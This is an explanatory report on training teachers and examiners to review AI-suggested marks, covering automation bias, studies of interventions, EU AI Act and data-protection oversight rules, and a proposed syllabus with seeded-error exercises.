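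When teachers rated the story as above or below grade level, they were about 5 percentage points less likely to put the Black child's work at grade level or higher. When they used a rubric with specific criteria, Quinn found no evidence of a difference. Teachers' racial attitudes, including their IAT scores, did not predict how biased their ratings were. This suggests that a school can reduce bias by changing the task, without first identifying prejudiced teachers.

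The result comes from one piece of writing in one survey, and finding no evidence of bias does not show that there was none. Many AI marking tools also work from a rubric already. The rubric gives the teacher criteria for checking the software's suggestion, but the software can still apply a criterion more harshly to some students. In Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, language models penalised informal phrasing even though the researchers had told them to ignore style. A teacher who reads "clarity: 2 out of 5" still has to decide whether the essay is unclear or just written in an unfamiliar style.

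### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who form their own view first have something to compare with the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this on 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to ask for it.

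The three designs that made people think first, which the researchers call *cognitive forcing*, reduced over-reliance compared with suggestions that came with explanations. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Cognitive forcing also mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, so the reviewers in a school who most need help might benefit least.

Spending longer on a decision is different from deciding first. In Puppart and Aru's trial, students who spent longer on ChatGPT's wrong answers rejected more of them, but those who spent longer on its correct answers also rejected more of those. These are only correlations, and difficult puzzles may have both slowed students down and made them doubtful. Still, they suggest that a compulsory delay could lead students to reject more answers without making them better at telling wrong answers from correct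 ones.

For a teacher, deciding before seeing the AI's mark uses up most of the time that the software saves. It also protects only the first judgement, because the teacher can still move towards the AI's mark afterwards. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people who always answered first still took on the AI's bias over time. A school could at least check for this by comparing a teacher's recorded first marks from September with those from June.

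### Explanations, sources and ranges

People often take the presence of a reason as a sign of quality, so explaining why the software suggested 12 may not reduce over-reliance, even though it lets a reviewer judge whether the reason is good. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations increased trust in correct and incorrect suggestions alike. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) also concludes from earlier studies that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance.

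*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes research in which sources worked better, encouraging people to accept correct suggestions and discouraging them from accepting incorrect ones. Most interventions fail to show this improvement in judgement. Sources probably helped because people can compare them with the suggestion, while an explanation may be just as persuasive when it is wrong. In marking, the nearest equivalent would be software that highlights the sentences behind each rating. A teacher could then see, for example, that the comment "lacks evidence" refers to a paragraph that cites two studies. Nobody appears to have tested whether this helps teachers catch biased marks.

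People are also less likely to rely on a wrong AI answer if it begins with an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depends on the wording. This would help markers only if the confidence the software expressed matched its accuracy.

The software can also show its uncertainty by suggesting several answers instead of one. Sterz and colleagues describe a statistical method that produces a set of answers with a known chance, such as 90%, of including the right one. In some tasks, people who had to choose from this set made more accurate decisions. A marking tool might offer "12 to 15", which would give the teacher no single number to anchor on. But a 90% chance overall could mean 95% for most students and 50% for a small group. If teachers had to stay within the range, they could not give a student the right mark when it lay outside.

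### Making reviewers accountable

People check more carefully when they may have to justify their results, provided that they must justify their accuracy. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used a simulated flight task like the one in their earlier experiment. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission.

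By contrast, paying the online workers and radiologists for accuracy made no clear difference. Having to explain a mistake to someone may motivate people more than a small bonus does, or extra effort may have helped more in some tasks than in others. It helped the students because they could check the aid against the rest of the screen, whereas rereading an essay may not reveal a small bias.

The effect of accountability also depends on what lecturers have to account for. Lecturers have a reason to check less if their head of department asks only whether the marks are in on time. They also have a reason to leave the AI's marks alone if they must justify in writing every mark they change but none they approve. A department could avoid this by asking them to justify a random sample of changed and approved marks.

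### Which interventions have been tested on teachers and on group gaps

The trials divide into those that tested reliance on automated advice and those that tested teachers' own bias, with almost no overlap.

| Intervention | Did people judge advice better? | Tested on teachers? | Tested on differences between groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the aid fail | Probably, but only for the kind of failure they had seen | No | No |
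| Short text about ChatGPT | No, they became more suspicious | No | No |
| Two-hour workshop | Possibly | No | No |
| Accuracy ratings for each case | Probably | No | No |
| Feedback on one's own IAT result | Not tested, no AI advice | Yes | Yes, in pupils' grades |
| Rubric | Not tested, no AI advice | Yes | Yes, in ratings of one story |
| Deciding first | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted | No | No |
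| Explanations alone | Generally not | No | No |
| Accountability for accuracy | Fewer errors, in a flight task | No | No |

The two interventions with the best evidence for fairness therefore address only the teacher's own bias. An IAT result or a rubric might make a teacher's own mark fairer, and a fairer teacher might be more likely to raise an AI's unjustified 12 to 15. But a teacher who has just learned to doubt their own judgement might instead accept the 12 because it seems more objective.

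Goulas and colleagues have registered one trial that trains teachers to check AI outputs and another that varies the students' names. To find out whether training narrows the gap between groups of students, researchers would need to combine the two and use software that marks one group too low. The software would also need to make enough correct suggestions to show which teachers have only learned to reject whatever it suggests.

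## What laws and official guidance require of reviewers

European law will soon require schools to train reviewers, although no trial has shown that training helps reviewers narrow the gap between groups of students. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use certain AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training. Most other official guidance on AI in education only recommends training, and the main texts leave its length and any final test to the institution.

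### Which educational uses the AI Act covers

The Act's human oversight duties apply to systems it classes as *high-risk*. Its Annex III, which Limante (2026) reproduces in *AI in Education*, lists four such uses in education: deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

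A marking tool can be high-risk even if a teacher makes the final decision. The examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* include systems that propose grades for tests, quizzes and exams that count towards a final evaluation, and a learning assistant whose reports help a teacher decide end-of-term grades. An app that corrects students' pronunciation is not high-risk if teachers do not use its results for grading. The examples do not include predictions that a student may fail, but these may be high-risk if a school uses them to steer the student's learning, because Annex III includes evaluations used in this way.

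Exam-proctoring software is high-risk under the Act, but software that checks homework for plagiarism against a database is not, because it does not monitor behaviour during a test. AI-writing detectors for coursework are probably not high-risk either, for the same reason. If so, the Act's rules on reviewers would not protect a student like the Australian nurse who waited six months to be cleared of misconduct.

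The Act also exempts some systems that have little influence on decisions. One of the European Commission's examples is a tool that looks for unusual patterns in teachers' past grading and passes them to a person to investigate. In another, less convincing example, a proctor who already suspects a student of cheating asks an AI to confirm or reject the suspicion. The Commission treats this as improving the result of a completed human activity. But if the AI analyses the behaviour that caused the suspicion, the proctor could count the same evidence twice, as Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists did.

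None of the duties for high-risk uses in education applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for Annex III uses will now start on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

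### What reviewers must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act applies to *providers*, the companies that develop AI systems. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable reviewers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results;
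- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. In a study by Bahner and colleagues, most trainees who had only heard a warning still missed the first fault that the aid did not report. A provider might argue that a similar warning on a marking screen satisfies Article 14, although the warning would do little to help a teacher find the wrong marks.

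Automation bias is the only bias that Article 14 mentions; it leaves out algorithm aversion, selective adherence and reviewers' own prejudice. A teacher could understand the software, know about automation bias and have full power to override marks, yet still accept low suggested marks more readily for some students than for others. Oversight under the Act is meant to reduce risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, but Article 14's list of reviewer abilities gives providers little guidance on helping reviewers avoid it.

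Article 26 applies to *deployers*, the organisations that use a system, such as schools, universities and exam bodies. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the Omnibus left this wording unchanged.

The Act does not specify how much training or support reviewers need. On an ordinary reading, a lecturer lacks authority if the department discourages changing AI marks, and lacks support if given only two minutes to check each essay. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when reviewers understand a system well enough. A school could plant errors in AI outputs to measure its reviewers' hit and false alarm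 rates, but the Act does not set a required level for either.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out other duties for deployers that affect reviewers. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. They must also tell students that they are subject to the system, which gives students a reason to question a surprising mark.

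Schools that control the system's automatic logs must keep them for at least six months. That is shorter than a school year, and the logs may include the AI's suggestion but not the teacher's final mark. A school could therefore follow the rule and still not be able to tell whether its teachers corrected the AI's mistakes equally well for different groups.

### A weaker duty to teach AI literacy

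Article 4 already applies, and it covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. A university that checks coursework with an AI-writing detector therefore has to consider its staff's *AI literacy*, meaning the skills and knowledge they need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks.

The original Article 4 required organisations to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, they only have to take measures to "support the development" of it. Under the new text, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur quotes in *AI literacy*, they do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. Organisations must still take account of what their staff already know, how they will use the system and whom they will use it on. A school with many pupils who are learning the language of instruction would therefore have good reason to teach staff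 how the software treats these pupils' writing.

The change may make little difference to how schools check what staff have learned. The European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers* had already stated that the original article did not oblige organisations to measure employees' knowledge. But the change also removed the standard of sufficiency, which a school could previously have failed to meet by offering a plainly inadequate course.

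According to the Bundesnetzagentur, organisations need no standard course, outside certificate or AI officer. It recommends keeping records, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. It also suggests three optional stages of content: the basics of data and AI, the organisation's own systems and their risks, and training for particular roles. Checking AI-suggested marks belongs in the third stage, so a school that stops after the basics may teach its reviewers very little about their task. In Puppart and Aru's small trial, a general lesson on ChatGPT did not clearly improve students' judgement.

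### When a person's involvement counts as meaningful

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply for some contracts, for decisions authorised by law and for explicit consent. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token check does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

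In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case was not about education, and many individual marks may be too minor to have a similarly significant effect. But if university staff almost always approve the degree results or admissions rankings an AI produces, the university could struggle to show that its staff make the decisions.

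The UK has since loosened its own version of the GDPR. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains that new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Article 22 generally banned solely automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, whereas the new articles allow more of them if organisations apply safeguards. Strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health. A decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, according to *Automated decision-making*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin.

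The reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. By that standard, an appeal panel that meets after a university has rejected an applicant does not make the original rejection a human decision. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) cites evidence in its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. It consulted on new guidance in spring 2026. A final version was expected later that year, followed by a statutory code of practice, according to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*.

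The AI Act and data protection law give institutions different incentives. Under the AI Act, a tool that suggests grades is still high-risk even if a teacher approves each one, and the school must ensure that the teacher's oversight is effective. Under data protection law, the special rules on automated decisions no longer apply if a human is meaningfully involved, and students lose the rights that come with those rules, such as the right to ask for human intervention. A university may therefore prefer to describe a quick approval as meaningful involvement.

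The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests a more cautious approach, in which an organisation presumes that decisions are automated if reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and applies effective oversight accordingly. The EDPS does not offer this as an interpretation of the law, but a university could adopt it as a policy for marks that lecturers nearly always approve.

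### Advice on training from data protection authorities

The EDPS defines the person who oversees a system as someone with proper training and enough authority to override it. Besides training and support, it recommends enough time for each review, stable and fair working conditions, and regular audits and sampling of decisions. Some of these measures address problems that training cannot solve. The EDPS notes, for example, that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right.

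The EDPS draws its advice on the content of training from a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, however experienced they were. The EDPS concludes that radiologists should learn the system's strengths and limits and might also be shown the confidence level of each prediction. The experiment shows that some safeguard is needed, but it does not show that this training would have been enough.

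The ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection*, which predates the UK's new rules, gives more detailed advice. Reviewers should learn how the system works, when and why it may mislead them, and how often it could be wrong. They should know how their expertise is meant to complement it, and be able to explain why they accepted or rejected an output. Having to explain both removes an incentive to accept the AI's marks unchanged.

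The ICO has also suggested "mystery shopping", a form of seeded error in which an organisation feeds the system misleading data to see whether reviewers disagree with the result. A school could use this to check whether its teachers notice mistakes in practice, which their attendance at a course would not show.

### Exam rules in England

England bans AI as the sole marker of regulated qualifications, partly because human judgement is required. Ofqual also cites bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency, and considers using AI as the only remote invigilator unlikely to comply with its rules. In January 2026, Ofqual (2026) described AI as promising for training markers and checking their work, but nowhere near ready to take over high-stakes marking. A July update left this approach unchanged, according to *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice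 from BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children.

The most specific rule for reviewers comes from the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the main exam boards. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) lets schools decide whether teachers may use AI to help mark coursework. If a school allows this, a human assessor must review all of the work and decide what mark it deserves "regardless of the outcomes of an AI tool". The assessor remains responsible for the mark.

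Reading all of the work should reduce errors of omission, because the teacher also sees passages that the software doesn't comment on. Ignoring the AI's mark is much harder, as the anchoring among Greek teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment suggests. JCQ does not require teachers to decide on a mark before seeing the AI's, so a conscientious teacher could follow the rule and still give a mark closer to the AI's than they otherwise would have.

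The rule drew criticism in November 2026. *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at a London school, objected that teachers had received no special training in marking with AI and could use any chatbot they liked. JCQ replied that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking, and that expert human oversight must remain in place. Ruling out AI as the primary means goes further than the 2025 document, which rules it out only as the sole marker.

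Schools must make sure that teachers are familiar with AI tools and their risks, but JCQ does not specify what this involves. Ofqual has been more demanding about wearable devices. In the *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, told exam boards to ensure that invigilators and other relevant staff have effective training on the misuse of these devices by summer 2027. The letter sets no similar deadline for teachers who review AI marks.

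### Guidance for teachers elsewhere

UNESCO's *AI competency framework for teachers* (2024) describes 15 competencies in five areas: a human-centred mindset, ethics, the foundations and applications of AI, teaching with AI, and professional learning. Each area has three levels, from acquiring basic knowledge to creating new approaches. Governments can use the framework to design their own courses. Because it covers much more than reviewing AI outputs, a country could follow it closely and still spend little time on how to check a mark suggested by AI.

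The European Commission's *Ethical guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching and learning for educators* (2022) take the form of questions for schools, including whether the teacher's role is clear, whether anything prevents over-reliance and whether staff have the training they need. The questions are useful for choosing a tool, but the guidelines do not define a satisfactory answer.

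Guidance in the United States mostly leaves the details to states and school districts. In 2023 the federal Department of Education recommended keeping "humans in the loop", and in 2025 it advised schools that AI bought with federal money should support teachers rather than replace them. In April 2025 the president ordered the department to prioritise AI training for teachers in its grants. Washington State advises schools to begin with human inquiry, then use AI, and end with human reflection. In 2025 Ohio passed a law requiring school districts to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, although a district can have a policy without training anyone to review AI outputs.

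The table compares what these texts ask for.

| Law or guidance | Who should receive training | In what | Binding? | Hours, content or test fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | People who oversee high-risk systems | Whatever their role requires | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | No |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff who use any AI system | AI literacy suited to their work | Yes, already | No |
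| EU and UK data protection law | Not stated, but reviewers must be competent to change the decision | Not stated | Yes | No |
| EDPS | People who oversee automated decisions | The system's strengths and limits | No | No |
| ICO guidance on AI | Human reviewers | Likely errors, their own role, giving reasons | No | Suggests content |
| JCQ | Teachers and assessors | AI tools and their risks | Yes, for exam centres | No |
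| UNESCO | Teachers | 15 competencies | No | Suggests content |
| European Commission guidelines | Teachers and school leaders | Safe and effective use | No | No |
| US federal guidance | Teachers | Using AI in education | No | No |

### Whether requiring oversight does more harm than good

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that people keep their discretion, and others called for meaningful human input. All of them relied on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green finds that the evidence does not support it.

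Green also objects that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems easier to accept. An exam body might hesitate to buy a marking tool that is biased against some students, but go ahead because a teacher will check every mark. If the teacher misses the bias, students are no better protected, and the exam body and the software company can blame the teacher. The EDPS warns of the same danger and cites Madeleine Elish's term for such a person, a "moral crumple zone". The person takes the blame and protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

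Green proposes replacing human oversight with *institutional oversight*. Before adopting an algorithm, a public body would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would also need empirical evidence that they could do what it expected of them. The public could then review this justification, and the body could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

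For AI marking, the exam body would have to test whether examiners correct wrong marks equally well for different groups of students. If examiners corrected 50% of wrong marks for one group and 40% for another, reliably detecting the difference would require about 385 wrong marks in each group, by a standard calculation. An exam body could arrange a test that large, but a single school could not, so schools would have to rely on tests by exam bodies, regulators or software companies. Teachers' working conditions in those tests might be better than in an ordinary school.

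Sterz and colleagues instead specify the conditions that make oversight effective, such as real power to intervene and enough knowledge to recognise a risk. The EDPS also agrees with much of Green's diagnosis. It considers that merely adding a person is unlikely to prevent harm, but treats this as a reason to organise oversight better. On this view, Green's evidence comes largely from badly designed arrangements, and giving up a safeguard that has sometimes worked would be a mistake. Allegheny County's call workers, for example, could look up families' original records and often did not follow a faulty risk score.

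This reply is stronger for mistakes that a reviewer can find in the material at hand than for small biases that appear only when many essays are compared. Specifying conditions also does not prove that reviewers who meet them will reduce bias. That still has to be tested, so the conditions are most useful as a guide to what Green's evidence should cover.

Green's approach also has a drawback. If a school's teachers mark some groups unfairly, delaying a fairer tool until there is proof that human review works would prolong the unfairness. The evidence should therefore compare AI-assisted marks both with the marks teachers give alone and with the AI's own marks.

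England's exam rules follow Green's principle only in part. Ofqual would need more evidence to accept AI as a sole marker. But JCQ lets schools introduce AI-assisted marking once they have considered data privacy, and doesn't require them to show first that their teachers can correct the AI's mistakes.

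## What training for reviewers in education should contain

The law leaves the content of reviewer training open, so schools, universities and exam bodies have to choose it themselves. The EDPS suggests covering at least how the system works, examples of its failures, the steps a reviewer must take, the tools for overriding an output, the purpose of the review, and criteria for a good decision when there is no single right answer. The syllabus below includes two topics missing from that list, reviewers' own biases and comparisons between groups of students.

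| Part | Skill | Practice | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's known errors | Predicting where the AI's marks may be wrong | Sorting answers by risk before seeing the AI's marks | One small study elsewhere, without a control group |
| Marking first | Forming an independent view | Writing down a mark, then revealing the AI's | Trial elsewhere, with online workers |
| Wrong outputs | Catching harsh and lenient errors without changing correct marks | Seeded errors with feedback | Trials elsewhere, with students in simulators |
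| Selective adherence | Noticing when trust in the AI depends on the student | Reviewing the same answers under different names | Trial with teachers for bias in their own grades; argument only for AI advice |
| Rubric | Basing each override on the work | Naming the criterion and the passage | Trial with teachers for rubrics; argument only for justifying overrides |
| Comparing groups | Finding bias that one essay does not reveal | Analysing marks that contain a known bias | Argument only |
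| Escalation | Recognising a problem that affects more than one mark | Short scenarios | Argument only, though exam boards have similar procedures |

### Learning where the system goes wrong

Reviewers need to know how their AI tool fails in their own subject. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* reports that AI marks for university work bunched towards the middle and were least accurate near grade boundaries and for the strongest and weakest students. The AI also gave too much credit for length and a wide vocabulary. A lecturer who knows this can recheck a short, original essay when the AI suggests an average mark.

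A tool may also be reliable on one criterion and unreliable on another. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports* (2026) therefore advises teachers to use AI to find the parts of a report that need their attention, but to decide for themselves what is right or wrong.

Errors linked to particular groups of students need more careful teaching. On the weakest essays, Gayed's model agreed with human raters 66% of the time for speakers of East Asian languages but only 48% for speakers of European languages, and when it disagreed about the European speakers' essays, it almost always scored them too high. A teacher who hears only that the tool favours Europeans might take a point off every German speaker's essay, including those it marked correctly. It is safer to teach reviewers which features of writing lead to scoring errors, where these are known, and have them check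 for those features in everyone's work.

Some evidence from outside education suggests that people can learn an AI's weaknesses. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025), 20 people said whether they would rely on an older OpenAI model for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then read descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and 18 of them improved when they judged the same questions again.

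The share of correct judgements rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Participants seem to have applied some descriptions to the wrong questions. Trainers could reduce this risk by pairing each known error with a similar answer that the tool marks correctly.

### Marking first and practising on wrong marks

Trainees practise marking first by reading an answer and writing down their own mark before they see the AI's mark and decide on a final one. A trainee who moves towards the AI's mark should point to something in the answer that they had overlooked.

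This habit does not protect against a bias that the teacher and the software share. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) examines language bias in AI scoring in physics and notes that earlier research found a similar bias in science and mathematics teachers. The practice set should therefore include correct ideas in poor prose and wrong ideas in fluent prose.

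Trainees also need practice with AI marks that are too high and too low, by varying amounts. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored teaching videos on a five-point scale, first alone and then with an AI's scores beside their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. Participants disagreed with 44% of these wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors, so an exercise with only large errors would make reviewers seem better at catching mistakes than they are.

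They also caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh, a difference that may be due to chance. At least half of the practice should still use scores that are too harsh, because the Greek teachers corrected such scores less fully when they thought an AI had given them.

### Selective adherence and rubrics

Reviewers rarely notice selective adherence, because they never see the same essay come from two different students. A trainer can test for it by giving all trainees the same answer with the same wrong mark, but using a different student name for each half of the group. If one half corrects the mark more often, the name may be influencing the team's decisions. In everyday marking, a teacher about to accept a doubtful mark can ask whether they would accept it for a student they think highly of.

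Schools should not use an Implicit Association Test (IAT) to identify biased reviewers, because the scores did not predict biased grading in Quinn's rubric experiment. Telling reviewers their own scores may still help them reflect, as the Italian trial suggests.

Reviewers also need training in how to use rubrics. Quinn writes in Education Next (2021) that the teachers in the rubric experiment had a simple task and no time limit, and that earlier research suggests rubrics do not make grading more reliable unless teachers learn how to use them. Exam boards already have a method for this, which *Online standardisation* describes in three phases. Examiners study papers alongside a mark scheme, practise on answers with access to the agreed mark and the reasons for it, and then mark a qualifying set.

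Trainee reviewers could follow the same phases and add a one-line reason to each override, such as "4 for evidence, not 2, because paragraph three compares two sources". A reason like "seems a stronger student" would not be acceptable, because it is about the student and not the work. Trainees should also justify some of the marks they accept.

### Comparing groups and escalating problems

Trainees can practise comparing groups by analysing a spreadsheet with the AI's marks, the final marks and independent marks for several hundred students. Suppose the AI marks groups A and B one point too low on average, and reviewers raise group A's marks by 0.8 points and group B's by 0.4. The final marks are then 0.2 points too low for A and 0.6 for B. Trainees should notice that the reviewers created this gap, and that adjusting the software to treat the groups alike would not close it.

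Reviewers should escalate problems that affect more than one mark. A teacher can correct a single error, but should report a tool that ignores the diagrams in three answers, because it is probably doing the same to colleagues' students. A teacher who suspects that the tool treats groups of students differently should tell someone who can check this across many classes. Trainees need to know whom to tell, how soon to expect a reply, who can pause the tool and what happens to marks that students have already received. The EDPS also recommends collecting complaints and appeals from the people affected, which could reveal errors that reviewers missed.

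Someone must also settle disagreements about the right mark. In exams, the principal examiner does this, mainly for practical reasons, according to *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers*.

### A two-hour exercise with seeded errors

Exam boards in England use seeded answers to check human markers. Ofqual's *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018) explains that senior examiners select real answers and agree a definitive mark and a tolerance for each. A school can adapt this method by attaching a wrong AI mark to some of the answers.

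The organiser starts with about 55 short answers from an earlier year, each around 100 words long, with the students' names removed. Three experienced teachers mark them without AI. The organiser drops the answers on which the teachers disagree widely and keeps 40. For an answer worth 7 out of 10, the tolerance might be one mark either way.

Of the 40 answers, 20 keep a correct AI mark. The other 20 have a wrong one, ten too harsh and ten too lenient, with errors of two to four marks. Real mistakes by the school's own tool are best, with invented ones to fill the gaps. The AI's comments should fit the wrong mark, or the mismatch will reveal the error. Another teacher then checks every wrong mark, because some will turn out to be defensible. Dong and colleagues had to discard 8 of the 34 scores they had altered.

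Finally, the organiser adds names that suggest two groups of students and divides the harsh and lenient errors equally between the groups. Half of the trainees see each answer under a name from the first group, and the other half see it under a name from the second.

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The trainer explains the mark scheme and says that some AI marks are wrong, but not how many |
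| 10–50 | Trainees review 20 answers with the AI's mark visible from the start |
| 50–90 | Trainees review 20 answers and write down their own mark before seeing the AI's |
| 90–120 | Feedback |

Half the trainees do the two marking parts in the opposite order. Each part contains ten planted errors. An error counts as caught only if the trainee's final mark is within the tolerance, since changing a wrong 4 to a wrong 10 does not help the student.

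In the feedback, trainees first see every error they missed and every correct mark they wrongly changed, with the agreed mark and the passage that justifies it. The trainer gives both kinds of mistake equal attention. Suppose one trainee caught 12 of the 20 errors and changed 3 correct marks, while another caught 16 and changed 9. The first is better at telling wrong marks from correct ones (d′ is about 1.3, against 1.0), despite having a lower hit rate. In the last ten minutes, the trainer goes over the whole team's results, comparing harsh errors with lenient ones, one set of names with the other, and marking first with seeing the AI's mark immediately. The trainer also explains why the names varied.

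The exercise is easier than real marking because the answers are short, the experienced teachers agreed on their marks and half of the AI's marks are wrong. Reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so schools could also place a few deliberate errors in ordinary marking. The student should receive the agreed mark rather than the reviewer's, as in the exam boards' procedure in Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016). The EDPS describes a similar method in airport security, where software inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them.

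### What the test scores can support

A single exercise gives only a rough estimate of a trainee's hit rate. If the true rate is H and the test has n seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(H(1 − H)/n)

For a trainee who catches half of all errors, a test with 20 seeded errors has a margin of error of 22 percentage points either way, so one sitting could easily give a score of 30% or 70%. With 100 seeded errors, the margin falls to about 10 points, but if only one mark in ten is wrong, as might be realistic, the trainee would have to review 1,000 answers.

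A pass mark would therefore misclassify many people. If trainees had to catch at least 10 of the 20 errors to pass, about one in eight with a true hit rate of 60% would fail, and about one in four with a true rate of 40% would pass. Trainers can use the scores to decide what someone should practise next, but the scores are too imprecise to justify certifying or disciplining anyone.

Differences in a trainee's hit rate between groups of students are even harder to measure. With ten seeded errors under each set of names, the margin of error for the difference is about 44 percentage points, so a trainee could catch seven errors for one group and four for the other by chance.

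Pooling the results of 12 trainees reduces this margin to about 13 points, and pooling 40 reduces it to about 7. These figures assume that every decision is independent, but the real margins are somewhat wider because some trainees are more careful than others and some errors are easier to spot. Schools should therefore check for group gaps in a team's pooled results, and small schools would have to combine their results with those of other schools. A gap shows that the team has a problem, but not which member is responsible.

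### Different training for different roles

People who do not understand their role tend to fall back on what they know. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 experienced graders 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers. Most began by re-marking every answer, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Some later looked for harsh marks that would make a student fail, while others looked for points the AI had given too freely. These approaches help different students, so training should tell reviewers what to prioritise.

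| Role | Main practice | Who takes over a wider problem |
|---|---|---|
| Classroom teacher | Marking with names hidden where possible; finding what AI feedback leaves out | Head of department |
| Exam marker | Applying the mark scheme to unfamiliar styles of writing; seeded errors during live marking | Team leader, then principal examiner |
| Misconduct panel | Judging the other evidence before seeing the detector's score | Head of academic integrity |
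| School or district auditor | Comparing groups; drawing random samples; arranging independent marking | Whoever can suspend the tool |

Classroom teachers need the most practice in avoiding selective adherence, which is following an AI's advice more readily when it matches what they already believe, because they know their pupils. They also need exercises on feedback, such as giving an AI the same essay with two different descriptions of the student, comparing its comments, and listing the advice that appears in only one set.

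Exam markers in England do not know who the students are, so their training on bias should focus on language and style. An examiner whose mark for a seeded answer is very different from the one the board has already set may have to stop marking while the board retrains and rechecks them, and the board may correct their earlier marking, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026). The same procedure would suit examiners who often approve wrong AI marks.

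A misconduct panel judges whether an accusation is true, so its practice cases need to be essays whose author is known. Half could be essays that students wrote under supervision, including some that a detector wrongly flagged, and half could be written by AI. Panel members would first assess the drafts, sources and the student's explanation, then see the detector's score and record whether it changed their minds. The panel should also agree beforehand how strong the evidence must be, because a false accusation and a missed case do different kinds of harm.

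Auditors need training in statistics more than practice in marking. They should be able to explain why a sample is too small and why equal error rates can hide errors in opposite directions. They also have to find enough independent markers, because they cannot judge the AI or the reviewers without independent marks.

### Refreshers when the model changes

A software update can make what reviewers were taught about a system's known errors out of date. When Dong and colleagues ran their system on Google's Gemini, it scored the visual aspects of videos 0.67 points too high on average. With a GPT model, the average bias was only 0.06 points, but overall accuracy against the experts' consensus was almost the same. A provider that switched models could therefore truthfully report that accuracy had not changed, while reviewers were still looking for the wrong errors.

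The number of weaknesses also changes from model to model. In a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five types that GPT-3.5 Turbo got wrong at least a third of the time, but only one that the newer GPT-4o got wrong that often.

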